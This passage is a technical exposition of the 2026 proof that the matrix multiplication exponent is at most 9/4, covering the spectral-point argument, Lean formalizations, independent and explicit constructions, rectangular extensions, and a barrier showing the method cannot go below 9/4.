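| P(2,1), P(2,2), P(2,1), P′(2,1), P(2,1), P(2,1) | tripling with b = 1, on P(2,4) |

The last row has four copies of P(2,1), one P′(2,1) and one P(2,2). The first five are matrix products of volume 2 each. The copy of P(2,2) is reused in the next round, which needs only three new copies. After k rounds, n = 3k + 1 copies of P(2,2) have become 4k copies of ⟨2,1,1⟩ and k copies of ⟨1,2,1⟩, with a total volume of 10k, plus one copy of P(2,2), which is dropped.

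Interpolation reduces the n copies of P(2,2) to three independent copies of ⟨1,1,n⟩, because each of the three values of f multiplies n other values. Three copies of ⟨1,1,n⟩ therefore give, asymptotically, a matrix product of volume 10k. Nesting this reduction in three orders of the tensor's legs makes the matrices square, so 27 independent products of n-by-n matrices are enough for one product of matrices of side 10k.

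With k = 100, for instance, 27 products of 301 × 301 matrices give one product of 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. The schoolbook method applied to 301 × 301 blocks would take about 37 block products.

### The catalyst

The n-by-n product appears on both sides of this reduction. A product of side 10k is a product of side c = 10k/n whose entries are n-by-n blocks, so the reduction is

27 copies of ⟨n,n,n⟩ → ⟨c,c,c⟩ ⊗ ⟨n,n,n⟩.

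(When c is not a whole number, one takes large powers and rounds down.) The factor ⟨n,n,n⟩ works as a catalyst: the reduction needs it and also returns it. We can therefore use it again. After N repetitions, 27^N copies of ⟨n,n,n⟩ have produced ⟨c,c,c⟩ nested N times, together with the same single factor ⟨n,n,n⟩. That factor multiplies the total cost by at most n³, however large N is, so its effect per repetition vanishes. What remains is c^ω ≤ 27, or

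ω ≤ 3 log 3 / log c.

A single round gives c = 10/4 and a useless bound of about 3.60. Ten rounds give 2.815 and a hundred give 2.746. As k grows, c approaches 10/3 and the bound approaches 3 log 3 / log(10/3), which is below 2.74.

A shorter argument gives a better bound and needs no catalyst. Interpolation computes P(2,4) with five multiplications, and applying tripling once turns P(2,4) into three matrix products of volume 2. The inequality for partial direct sums then gives 6^(ω/3) ≤ 5, so ω ≤ 3 log 5 / log 6 < 2.695.

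Both bounds are weaker than Schönhage's 1981 bound. Better bounds need longer polynomials, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly as the polynomials get longer. One has to decide which pieces to trade, how far to lengthen a polynomial before tripling it, and when to take powers.

### Spectral points and duality

Strassen's theory avoids this search. A spectral point is a function φ that assigns a nonnegative number to every tensor and follows four rules:

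- A single multiplication has the value 1.
- φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T).
- φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S)·φ(T).
- If S is a restriction of T, then φ(S) ≤ φ(T).

The last rule also holds for degenerations. According to Doğan and colleagues, OpenAI's manuscript calls these functions tensor characters. Together they form the asymptotic spectrum.

A simple spectral point is the number of non-redundant variables on one leg. For ⟨n,n,n⟩ its value is n², because the variables on each leg are the n² entries of a matrix.

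Every spectral point φ gives a lower bound on the number of multiplications needed to compute a tensor T. Since φ equals r on r independent multiplications, φ(T) ≤ r whenever r multiplications are enough to compute T. In the leg-counting example, this bound gives ω ≥ 2.

Strassen's duality theorem is the converse. If φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ, then large powers of T reduce to equally large powers of S, up to a factor that doesn't affect exponents. *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026) notes that the theorem characterizes all such reductions among tensors built from a given list by direct sums and tensor products. In particular, 2^ω is the largest value that any spectral point takes on ⟨2,2,2⟩.

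To prove ω ≤ 9/4, we therefore only need to show that no spectral point has a value above 2^(9/4) on ⟨2,2,2⟩. A good combination of the reductions must then exist, even if nobody has written it down. The proof uses only the four rules, so it doesn't need a list of the spectral points. Strassen constructed a family of them called support functionals, but nobody knows whether there are others.

### How the reductions become inequalities

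Let φ be a spectral point, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the base-2 logarithms of its values on ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩. Each lies between 0 and 1. Since ⟨2,2,2⟩ is the tensor product of these three tensors, the value of φ on it is 2^σ, where σ = p₁ + p₂ + p₃. The aim is to show that σ is at most 9/4. We know σ is at least 2, because a large n-by-n matrix product yields about n² independent multiplications.

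Tripling swaps two legs of the middle piece, and φ may have different values on P(a,b) and P′(a,b). Li handles this by averaging over all six orders of the legs. In a slightly different notation, define

v(T) = (the product of the values of φ on T in all six leg orders)^(1/(2σ)).

This number doesn't depend on the order of the legs. It still multiplies under tensor products, and it can't increase under degeneration. For a matrix product ⟨k,l,m⟩, it equals the volume klm. For r independent multiplications, it equals r^(3/σ), because all six values are r.

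Volumes add in partial direct sums, and v behaves in the same way:

v(S ⊕₁ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

To prove this, take the N-th power of S ⊕₁ T and keep the h summands that contain S exactly m times. By separation, 2h − 1 copies of this bundle yield h independent copies of a summand tensored with ⟨1,1,h⟩. Applying v to both sides shows that the bundle has at least the value

2^(−3/σ)·h·v(S)^m·v(T)^(N−m).

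By the binomial theorem, summing this over all m gives (v(S) + v(T))^N times the constant in front. Taking N-th roots then removes the constant and the factor N + 1.

Amanov and colleagues work with a single φ instead of the average. They prove that φ^(1/p₁) has this property whenever p₁ is positive, and they combine the leg orders only at the end.

The example with a = 2 now takes one line. Write v(a,b) for v(P(a,b)). Four copies of P(2,2) that share f have the value 4·v(2,2), and they become five matrix products of volume 2 and one P(2,2). So

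4·v(2,2) ≥ 10 + v(2,2),

which gives v(2,2) ≥ 10/3. Interpolation gives v(2,2) ≤ 3^(3/σ), and together these are the earlier bound 3 log 3 / log(10/3). The repeated rounds and the catalyst have become ordinary algebra, since moving v(2,2) to the left side does the work of feeding the leftover copy into the next round.

### From the inequalities to 9/4

For general a and b, the reductions give these relations:

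- v(a,b) = v(b,a), because exchanging f and g only swaps two legs.
- v(a,1) = a, because P(a,1) is a matrix product of volume a.
- v(a,b+1) + v(a,b−1) ≤ 2·v(a,b) for b ≥ 2, by the concavity degeneration.
- v(a,3b+a−1) ≥ 3·v(a,b), by tripling.
- v(a,a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/σ), by interpolation.

The third relation explains the name "concavity": as b increases by one, the gain in v(a,b) never gets larger. Going from b to 3b + a − 1 takes 2b + a − 1 steps, and by tripling the total gain is at least 2·v(a,b). The first step has the largest gain, so it is at least the average:

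v(a,b+1) − v(a,b) ≥ 2·v(a,b)/(2b + a − 1).

In other words, lengthening g by one coefficient multiplies v by at least 1 + 2/(2b + a − 1).

To get from v(a,a) to v(a+1,a+1), lengthen g first, which gives a factor of at least 1 + 2/(3a − 1). By symmetry, we can then lengthen f in the same way, for another factor of at least 1 + 2/(3a). Both factors are at least 1 + 2/(3a). Bernoulli's inequality says that (1 + 2/(3a))^(3/2) is at least 1 + 1/a, so

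v(a+1,a+1)/v(a,a) ≥ (1 + 2/(3a))² ≥ ((a + 1)/a)^(4/3).

Since v(1,1) = 1, multiplying these ratios gives v(a,a) ≥ a^(4/3).

Raising this to the power 2σ turns it into a statement about φ itself. The values of φ on P(a,a) in the six leg orders multiply to at least a^(8σ/3). By interpolation, each of them is at most 2a − 1. Therefore

a^(8(p₁+p₂+p₃)/3) ≤ (2a − 1)⁶ < 64a⁶

for every a. If the exponent on the left were larger than 6, the left side would eventually overtake the right side, whatever the constant 64. So 8(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3 ≤ 6, which means p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4. This holds for every spectral point, and duality gives ω ≤ 9/4.

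The bound of 9/4 depends on v(a,a) growing like a^(4/3). If v(a,a) grew like a^x, the same argument would give ω ≤ 3/x, so an exponent of 2 would need x = 3/2.

Duality also converts the inequality back into a reduction between tensors. This reduction is the earlier comparison of (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications with matrices of side a⁸. The 18 factors are P(a,a) in each of its six leg orders, with each order taken three times.

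For a fixed a, the estimate a^(4/3) throws away a useful constant. Multiplying the exact factors instead gives a better bound, which Amanov and colleagues also state:

ω ≤ 3 log(2a − 1) / log(((3a − 1)/2) · Π (3k + 1)/(3k)), with k from 1 to a − 1.

This bound is about 2.737 for a = 2, 2.493 for a = 10 and 2.344 for a = 1,000. It first falls below 2.371177 at a = 190, compared with about a = 390,000 for the simpler formula. These values apply in the limit of large powers, and duality doesn't show how large the powers must be. Shpilka and others addressed that question with explicit algorithms.

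### How OpenAI's own version differs

OpenAI's manuscript uses the same ideas but arranges them differently. According to Li, it mixes the polynomial reductions with the inequalities they imply for spectral points, whereas Li, like Amanov and colleagues, states the reductions separately. It also combines separation and the overhead of interpolation in a single proposition. Li finds no step that requires the manuscript's restriction to the complex numbers.

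The September manuscript with the bound 2.258 already contained a version of the separation step. Li reports that this version removed unwanted terms by setting variables to zero, as Coppersmith and Winograd had done, instead of using powers of ε. Its main starting tensor was CW₁, the smallest Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, which can also be described as multiplying two polynomials with three coefficients each and discarding all terms from t³ upwards. The October manuscript replaced CW₁ with full polynomial products of any length.

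### What comes from the laser method and what is new

Like the laser method, the proof takes large powers of a tensor of low border rank and keeps only summands of one type. The exponent (i − ℓ)² also goes back to Strassen, who used squares in the same way to make blocks of a tensor independent. Li describes the separation step as an asymmetric use of Strassen's laser method, because it starts with different numbers of blocks on the three legs, as asymmetric hashing does.

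The difference lies in what happens to the overlapping pieces. The laser method keeps only independent ones, which for Strassen's tensor leads to

4·q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³,

which is best at q = 5 and gives ω < 2.48. The new argument combines the pieces into one larger matrix product and gets

2^ω·q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³.

Since ω is at least 2, the second inequality is never weaker. The factor 4 is the number of independent products, and the factor 2^ω is the value of a 2-by-2 matrix product. The mergers in higher powers recovered some of the difference between these factors, and separation recovers all of it for pieces that share a leg.

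The use of a catalyst is also new. Separation adds a polynomial multiplication, which needs few scalar multiplications because of interpolation, not because of the pattern of zeros in an array. Li explains that the limits proved by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall therefore don't apply to the new argument, even when it starts from a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

Polynomial multiplication was already well understood. Its tensor has many more terms than CW_q at a similar border rank, but most of them overlap in the middle coefficients, and Li says the laser method had no good way to use them. The concavity and tripling degenerations turn those terms into matrix products.

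Li regards the separation result as the main conceptual advance, more important than the bound itself. He had conjectured an equivalent statement in the spring of 2026 and knew that it would lower the bound from Strassen's tensor to 2.322. The statement held when he tested it on the support functionals, but he could not prove it in general, despite several attempts, computational experiments and consultations with AI models. OpenAI's manuscripts proved it a few months later.

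## Computer checks, independent proofs and extensions of the October theorem

OpenAI published its 9/4 manuscript with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Over the next five weeks, other researchers wrote several more proofs, both formal and informal, and extended the bound to every field and to rectangular matrices.

### What a Lean proof settles

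Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and previously accepted results. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry" or adding an axiom, but a reader can search for both. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which covers proofs that OpenAI released in August, found neither in the main files.

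The kernel can't check whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the manuscript's title, so a person has to read the statement and its definitions. If they are wrong, Lean gives no warning, and the result is a true theorem about something else.

The 9/4 theorem says that for every positive ε there is a constant C such that, for every n, C·n^(9/4+ε) operations are enough to multiply two n×n matrices. If "for every n" came before "there is a constant C", C could depend on n and the statement would be trivial, because the schoolbook method satisfies it with C = 2n. Lean would accept a proof of that version too, so a reader has to check the order of the phrases. A reader also has to check which operations count, what a program may do and which numbers it works with.

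A theorem's formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Maier read the Lean statement of the November theorem and found it short and readable. He noticed that it covers only programs without division, whereas the manuscript allows division.

OpenAI's Lean proof of the upper bound has about 20,700 lines, including a good deal of general-purpose code, and covers the complex numbers. From 7 October, Navot, Marwaha and Zuiddam released Lean proofs for every field. In November, Doğan and colleagues published their own proof along with a formalization. For Rafael Pass's proof in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, an AI system called Aristotle wrote about 3,600 lines of Lean in a single run. That code uses the standard library's definition of matrix multiplication, and its operation count includes additions. Since several of these proofs follow different arguments, a faulty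 definition in one is less likely to go unnoticed.

OpenAI withdrew the three algebraic geometry manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. None of them had a Lean proof. Lean's kernel rejects a proof step with a wrong sign, although it can't catch a wrong sign in the statement being proved. Maier therefore gives more weight to the formalized parts of the collection. The withdrawals can't be used to estimate an error rate for the unformalized manuscripts, because no one could have read most of them in a day.

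### Separation in every characteristic

The 20,700-line Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help a person see why, or whether the argument works in other settings. The first papers to address these questions are dated 9 October, three days after the release.

In *Polynomial Separation of a Shared Tensor Leg and Matrix Multiplication*, Lü (2026) reworked the separation step, which gives each of M computations its own copy of an input they share. OpenAI's version needs 5M runs of the combined computation and uses complex roots of unity to cancel unwanted combinations. If ζ is a primitive L-th root of unity, the average of 1, ζ^k, ζ^(2k), …, ζ^((L−1)k) is 1 when L divides k and 0 otherwise. Taking this average requires dividing by L, which is impossible in a field where L equals zero. For example, every even L is zero in a field of characteristic 2.

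Lü treats the M copies of the shared input as the values of one polynomial at M points. The h-th computation evaluates this polynomial at a distance proportional to ε from the h-th point. As ε goes to zero, only the value at that point remains, which is the computation's own copy. Lü then finishes with ordinary interpolation, which takes 2M − 1 runs and needs no roots of unity.

Needing fewer runs doesn't improve the exponent, but the new step works in every characteristic. Lü checked that the rest of OpenAI's argument does too (for instance, the tripling step never divides by 3), so the bound of 9/4 holds over every algebraically closed field.

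### A proof that builds the algorithm

For every positive γ, Pass constructs a single identity, like Strassen's of 1969, for multiplying v-by-v matrices with fewer than v^(9/4+γ) multiplications. Applying the identity recursively to blocks, as Strassen did, gives the algorithm. This avoids Strassen's duality theorem, which shows only that a good combination of reductions exists.

His building block is a "polynomial packing", which computes many polynomial products from fewer multiplications. Let A be a polynomial with a coefficients, and let P₁ to P_{c+1} be polynomials with b coefficients each. Form the c polynomials

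E_j = P_j − t·P_{j+1}

and multiply each of them by A. In the sum AE₁ + t·AE₂ + … + t^(c−1)·AE_c, the intermediate products cancel, which leaves AP₁ − t^c·AP_{c+1}. If c is large enough, these two parts don't overlap and we can read off AP₁. Subtracting AE₁ from AP₁ gives t·AP₂, and continuing in this way gives all the other products. So c multiplications have produced c + 1 products. But each E_j has one coefficient more than the P's, and this cancels the gain.

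The saving comes from the gap between the two parts. If c is at least a + 2b − 1, at least b coefficients between AP₁ and t^c·AP_{c+1} are zero. Pass takes one more polynomial Q, with a + b − 1 coefficients, and adds ε times one of its coefficients to each E_j at position t^b, which doesn't make E_j longer. The sum then also contains ε·t^b·AQ, and b coefficients of AQ fall into the gap, where dividing by ε recovers them. The other coefficients of AQ add errors that vanish as ε goes to 0.

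A small case has A = a₀ + a₁t, numbers p₁ to p₄ in place of the P's, and Q = q₀ + q₁t. The three polynomials to multiply by A are

- E₁ = p₁ − p₂t + εq₀t
- E₂ = p₂ − p₃t + εq₁t
- E₃ = p₃ − p₄t

The coefficient of t² in AE₁ + t·AE₂ + t²·AE₃ is ε(a₀q₁ + a₁q₀). Interpolation computes each of the three products with three multiplications. These nine multiplications yield A times each of the four numbers, as well as the inner product a₀q₁ + a₁q₀. Computing all of these directly would take ten.

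In general, one extra coefficient per polynomial multiplies the number of products by (c + 2)/c. With c = a + 2b − 1, this is 1 + 2/(a + 2b − 1), the same factor that the spectral proof obtains from concavity and tripling as an inequality about spectral points. The argument here instead gives a procedure that one could carry out.

To increase this small gain, Pass uses polynomials in 2d variables and applies the packing in each variable in turn. In half the variables, he uses a version with the second and third legs exchanged. This gives (c + 2)^(2d) products from c^(2d) multiplications. The products differ in shape because some variables give all coefficients and others give only the middle ones. He keeps the products with d variables of each type, which reduces their number by a factor of at most d + 1. With c = 4 and d = 1, for example, 16 multiplications give 36 products, and he keeps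 26 of them.

An interpolation step similar to Lü's then gives every product its own left factor, at a cost of less than a factor of two. Combining three versions with different leg orders reduces all three dimensions of the matrices. Together, these steps exchange large matrices for smaller ones whose entries are longer polynomials. Pass starts with ordinary matrices, whose entries count as polynomials of length 1, and repeats the exchange. Each round multiplies the length by about 1 + 3/(c − 1). At the end, interpolation multiplies the long polynomials cheaply. The construction reaches every exponent above

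(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This expression is 3 for c = 2, about 2.367 for c = 10 and about 2.261 for c = 100. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression tends to (3/2)·(3/2) = 9/4.

The identity contains only rational numbers, so the algorithm multiplies integer matrices exactly. If the entries have B bits, the intermediate results have on the order of B + log n bits. The algorithm is still impractical, and Pass calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous.

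Shpilka had published an explicit algorithm three days before Pass. According to Doğan and colleagues, both constructions reach exponents below 9/4 + ε for every positive ε. The proofs are new, but Shpilka and Pass did not discover the method independently. Pass's packing, for example, generalizes OpenAI's tripling step.

### Tensor value in place of spectral points

Doğan and colleagues also avoid spectral points, but do not construct an algorithm. They use a version of the tensor value, a quantity that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990 to measure how much matrix multiplication one can extract from a tensor.

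Take N copies of a tensor T in each of its six leg orders, together with h independent products of d-by-d matrices as helpers. Suppose this collection can be reduced to g independent products of m-by-m matrices. The value of T is then at least

(g·m^ω / (h·d^ω))^(1/(6N)),

and it is defined as the supremum of these numbers over all such reductions. The helpers act as the catalyst did in the earlier example, and dividing by h·d^ω removes their contribution.

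The value can't exceed the asymptotic rank of T. In the long run, the g products need about g·m^ω multiplications. Computing them through the reduction takes about h·d^ω multiplications for the helpers and the 6N-th power of the asymptotic rank for the copies of T. If the value were larger than the asymptotic rank, the reduction would compute the products with fewer multiplications than they require.

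The tensor value, raised to the power 3/ω, satisfies the same inequalities as v in the spectral proof, with ω in place of σ. The rest of the argument is unchanged and gives ω ≤ 9/4. This proof doesn't use duality, because the tensor value is defined directly through reductions and ω.

Filmus developed a related proof that uses the classical tensor value and also covers rectangular matrices.

### Rectangular matrices

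Write ω(a,b,c) for the exponent of multiplying an n^a-by-n^b matrix by an n^b-by-n^c matrix. The order of a, b and c doesn't affect it, so we can assume a ≥ b ≥ c. Uznański (2026), in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, proved that

- ω(a,b,c) = a + b if c(a + b) ≤ ab
- ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc) otherwise

For a = b = c = 1, the second line gives 9/4. Uznański's proof covers fields of characteristic zero, and Amanov and colleagues extended it to every field.

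An n²-by-n matrix times an n-by-n² matrix falls under the first line, since a = b = 2 and c = 1 give c(a + b) = ab = 4. The product therefore takes n⁴ operations, up to an arbitrarily small addition to the exponent. No algorithm can have a lower exponent, because the product has n⁴ entries. For n = 1,000, that is 10¹² entries, and the schoolbook method takes 10¹⁵ multiplications.

The theorem for square matrices isn't enough to prove this. Cutting both matrices into n-by-n blocks gives n² block products with n^2.25 operations each, for a total of n^4.25.

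The difference arises because the square proof discards information. For a spectral point, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ again be the base-2 logarithms of its values on ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩. Its value on ⟨n²,n,n²⟩ is n^(2p₁+2p₂+p₃). The square proof averages over the six leg orders, so it shows only that p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4. This allows p₁ = p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 1/4, which again gives the exponent 4.25.

Uznański tracks how the value of a polynomial product grows in each leg order separately. He also shows that multiplying polynomials m times as long yields m independent copies of the original product, so he can compare growth at any scale. He obtains a stronger restriction. If we write each pᵢ as cos²θᵢ, with θᵢ between 0 and 90 degrees, the three angles add up to at least 90 degrees. The values 1, 1 and 1/4 give angles of 0, 0 and 60 degrees, so no spectral point can have them.

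To find the largest possible exponent, we can assume that the angles add up to exactly 90 degrees, because smaller angles mean larger values of p. Let φ = θ₁ + θ₂. Then 2p₁ + 2p₂ is at most 2 + 2·cos φ, and p₃ = sin²φ. So

2p₁ + 2p₂ + p₃ ≤ 2 + 2·cos φ + sin²φ = 4 − (1 − cos φ)²,

which is never more than 4. By duality, the exponent is 4. In the square case, the maximum occurs at three angles of 30 degrees, where each p is 3/4 and the sum is 9/4.

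The exponent for multiplying an n-by-n^κ matrix by an n^κ-by-n matrix is 2 for κ up to 1/2 and at most 1 + κ + 1/(4κ) for larger κ. This raises the lower bound on α, the largest κ for which the exponent is 2, to 1/2, from 0.321334 with the laser method and 0.465 in OpenAI's September manuscript. When n = 1,000,000, κ = 1/2 corresponds to an inner dimension of 1,000.

| κ | Uznański's bound | Bound from cutting into square blocks | Lower bound from the number of entries |
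|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.125 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.0167 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.1125 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.6667 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.125 | 3.25 | 3 |

Many graph algorithms depend on rectangular products. Zwick's method for shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in an unweighted directed graph takes about n^(2+μ) operations, where μ is the value of κ at which the exponent equals 1 + 2κ. With the new bound, μ is 1/2, so the running time falls from about n^2.5275 to n^2.5. Uznański combines his bound with another recent algorithm to reach n^2.4999. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices with at most n^1.25 nonzero entries each now takes about n² operations. By November, *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights* (2026) used the exponent 2 at κ = 1/2.

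The method also works for tensors with more than three legs. Matrix multiplication corresponds to a triangle, with a vertex for each leg and an edge for each index that two legs share. In *Asymptotic Rank of Weighted Graph Tensors via Completely Positive Bounds*, Huanyi Zhou (2026) proved that the corresponding tensor for k vertices, all joined to each other, has exponent at most k²/4. This bound is 9/4 for the triangle and 4 for four vertices, where 4 is the exact value. Covering the four-vertex graph with triangles and using the 9/4 theorem gives the weaker bound 4.5.

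### How the authors used language models

Maier lists Pass, Lü, and Amanov and colleagues as human researchers who reproduced OpenAI's bound. Pass and Lü both credit language models with part of the work.

Lü thanks GPT 6.1 Sol and Deepseek V4.1 Flash for closing a gap in an earlier proof, checking the final one and formatting the paper. Pass says the main ideas are his own, but he used OpenAI's Codex to study the manuscript, try out constructions and write most of the text. The idea of interpolating at the points i + εj also came from Codex, after Pass asked it to separate the shared inputs with a decoding method from coding theory. These points are all different, so they can hold different right factors. For a given i, though, they merge as ε goes to zero, so the left factor stays the same.

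Uznański went furthest, obtaining his proofs, analysis and text entirely through Codex with GPT-6.1. He read the note in full and takes responsibility for it, but claims no credit. Thirteen days later, Amanov and colleagues published their own proof of his rectangular bounds.

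## Why the October method cannot go below 9/4

Amanov and colleagues extended the 9/4 bound to every field and, in the same paper, proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a better bound. They call this result an operational barrier. It limits one way of constructing algorithms, so a different construction could still do better.

### Barriers and lower bounds

A barrier applies only to algorithms that a stated list of tools can produce, whereas a proof of the lower bound ω ≥ 9/4 would have to show that no algorithm multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^2.2 operations.

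It is still true that the laser method on the tensor CW₅ cannot give a bound below 2.3078. OpenAI's bound is lower because that theorem doesn't cover the separation step. Li mentions an earlier OpenAI manuscript that used only the laser method, with a complicated higher-order analysis, and lowered the record only slightly.

Rectangular matrix multiplication has barriers of the same kind. In *Barriers for Rectangular Matrix Multiplication*, Christandl, Le Gall and colleagues (2020) proved that arguments based on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors cannot show that multiplying an n-by-n^κ matrix by an n^κ-by-n matrix has exponent 2 when κ is above 0.6218. Their result does not rule out arguments based on other tensors.

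### Why irreversibility gives no useful limit

No bound on ω obtained through a fixed tensor can be lower than twice the tensor's irreversibility. Irreversibility measures the loss from building the tensor out of independent multiplications and then turning it back into them. The October proof uses a fixed tensor, the tensor product of P(a,a) in all six leg orders, so this theorem limits the bound it can give.

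By interpolation, 2a − 1 multiplications are enough for P(a,a). In the other direction, P(a,a) yields a independent multiplications. To extract them, multiply

- xᵢ by ε^(2(i−1)²)
- yⱼ by ε^(2(j−1)²)
- zₖ by ε^(−(k−1)²)

Every term of P(a,a) has k = i + j − 1, so the three exponents of ε add up to (i − j)². As ε goes to zero, only the terms with i = j remain. These are x₁y₁z₁, x₂y₂z₃, x₃y₃z₅ and so on, and no two of them share a variable.

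The same two facts hold in every leg order, so the irreversibility is at most log(2a − 1)/log a. The floor for ω is at most twice that, which is 2.2493 for a = 256, 2.2005 for a = 1,000 and 2.1003 for a = 1,000,000. This upper limit on the floor tends to 2, the trivial lower bound, as a grows. The proof uses arbitrarily long polynomials, so irreversibility can't explain why the proof stops at 9/4.

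OpenAI's manuscript also compares its argument with known barriers, including those for the laser method. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the techniques in OpenAI's October release, cautions that this comparison doesn't show that the argument avoids every possible barrier. The argument is subject to the operational barrier.

### What the operational barrier covers

The barrier applies to the five facts about polynomial multiplication that the proof uses: interpolation, separation, concavity, tripling and the fact that P(1,b) is a matrix product.

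A proof may apply reductions one after another, side by side or nested, and may permute the legs. It may also apply concavity and tripling to some pieces of a partial direct sum and leave the others unchanged. Amanov and colleagues add the routine steps that any such proof needs, such as dropping a piece, shortening a polynomial or computing a polynomial product term by term.

They use formal expressions to give "however one combines them" an exact meaning. An expression is a written combination of polynomial multiplication tensors, such as P(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,3). One expression reduces to another only if the listed rules lead from the first to the second. Two expressions can represent the same tensor even if the rules don't lead from one to the other. The barrier therefore applies only to reductions that these rules can derive, and there may be other reductions between the tensors.

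The theorem is that if the rules derive the product of two n-by-n matrices from r multiplications, then r ≥ n^(9/4). For n = 16, r must be at least 16^(9/4) = 512. The schoolbook method uses 4,096 multiplications and Strassen's recursion uses 2,401. A derivation with r multiplications gives the bound log r/log n on ω, so no derivation gives a bound below 9/4, and the bounds from a sequence of ever larger derivations can't converge to a limit below 9/4 either.

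Taking large powers does not avoid the barrier, even with an extra factor that grows more slowly than any exponential. The barrier therefore also applies to the comparison of (2a − 1)¹⁸ multiplications with matrices of side a⁸, which the October proof obtains through duality.

### The function F*

Nobody can check infinitely many derivations one by one. Amanov and colleagues instead construct a single function, F*, that gives every expression a positive number and has these properties:

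- A single multiplication has the value 1.
- The value of a direct sum is the sum of the values, and the value of a tensor product is their product.
- If the rules derive T from S, then F*(T) ≤ F*(S).
- The value of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 2^(9/4), and more generally the value of ⟨n,n,n⟩ is n^(9/4).

The value of r independent multiplications is r, so deriving ⟨n,n,n⟩ from them under the rules requires r ≥ n^(9/4), and the method cannot prove an exponent below 9/4. A catalyst does not change this bound, because its value multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels.

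In optimization, such a function is called a dual certificate, an object that proves no solution can be better than a given value. The October argument uses only the listed rules, so it also shows that no function with the first three properties has a value above 2^(9/4) on ⟨2,2,2⟩. F* reaches this maximum, so the certificate matches the October bound exactly, and no combination of these rules can prove a lower one.

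The formula for F* uses the lengths of the three legs. For P(a,b) they are a, b and a + b − 1. If a polynomial multiplication tensor has legs of lengths x, y and z, and m is the smallest of the three, then

F* = ((3m − 1)/2)^(1/4) · ((x + y + z − m)/2)^(3/4).

For partial direct sums, the 4/3 powers of the values add up:

F*(S ⊕₁ T)^(4/3) = F*(S)^(4/3) + F*(T)^(4/3).

For P(1,b), m is 1 and the other two legs have length b, so F*, the value of ⟨1,1,b⟩, is b^(3/4). The formula doesn't depend on the order of the legs, so ⟨b,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,b,1⟩ have the same value. The tensor product of all three is ⟨b,b,b⟩, which therefore has the value b^(9/4).

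### Checking the tripling step

Tripling turns P(a,3b+a−1) into two copies of P(a,b) and one copy of P′(a,b), the version with two legs swapped. All three pieces have the same value. Since the 4/3 powers add up, we have to check that

3·F*(P(a,b))^(4/3) ≤ F*(P(a,3b+a−1))^(4/3).

If a is at most b, the smallest leg of P(a,b) is a, and the formula gives

F*(P(a,b))^(4/3) = ((3a − 1)/2)^(1/3) · (a + 2b − 1)/2.

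Replacing b by 3b + a − 1 leaves the first factor unchanged and turns a + 2b − 1 into 3a + 6b − 3, which is three times as large. The two sides are then equal, so tripling loses nothing. If a is larger than b, there can be a small loss. For example, when a = 2 and b = 1, the left side is 6 and the right side is about 6.107.

The table gives the values of F* for small cases of four of the ingredients.

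| Ingredient | Reduction | F* before | F* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 3 multiplications → P(2,2) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Concavity | P(2,2) ⊕₁ P(2,2) → P(2,3) ⊕₁ P(2,1) | 4.204 | 4.188 |
| Tripling | P(2,4) → P(2,1) ⊕₁ P′(2,1) ⊕₁ P(2,1) | 3.885 | 3.834 |
| Separation | (⟨1,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,1,1⟩) ⊗ P(2,2) → (⟨1,1,1⟩ ⊕ ⟨1,1,1⟩) ⊗ P(1,2) | 4.204 | 3.364 |

Amanov and colleagues prove that the value does not rise for any size. Concavity also holds exactly when a is smaller than b, because F*(P(a,b))^(4/3) then grows by the same amount each time b increases by one.

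Interpolation uses 2a − 1 multiplications for P(a,a), whose value is only (3a − 1)/2. The ratio is always below 4/3, and a constant factor matters less to the exponent as a grows, so the October bounds for fixed a approach 9/4 from above.

The October proof depends on a quantity v(a,a) that grows at least as fast as a^(4/3). Faster growth would have given a better bound, but the formula shows that it doesn't follow from the inequalities used in the proof. The 4/3 power of F* satisfies the same inequalities, and on P(a,a) it is ((3a − 1)/2)^(4/3), which grows only like a^(4/3). The proof by Doğan and colleagues also uses these inequalities, so it can't get below 9/4 either.

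### Rectangular matrices and earlier optimality proofs

Amanov and colleagues prove the barrier for rectangular matrices with versions of F* that treat the three legs differently. They choose positive weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ that add up to 1. The values of ⟨1,1,n⟩, ⟨n,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,n,1⟩ are then n^p₁, n^p₂ and n^p₃, where

p₁ = θ₁/((1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃))

and p₂ and p₃ follow the same pattern. With equal weights, all three exponents are 3/4.

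For an n-by-n^κ matrix times an n^κ-by-n matrix with κ = 0.8, the best weights are 3/13, 5/13 and 5/13. They give p₁ = 39/64 and p₂ = p₃ = 0.8125. The barrier is then 0.8·p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 2.1125, which is Uznański's upper bound for this shape. The barrier equals his upper bound for every other shape too, so the ingredients can't improve any of his bounds. In particular, they can't show that the exponent is 2 for any κ above 1/2.

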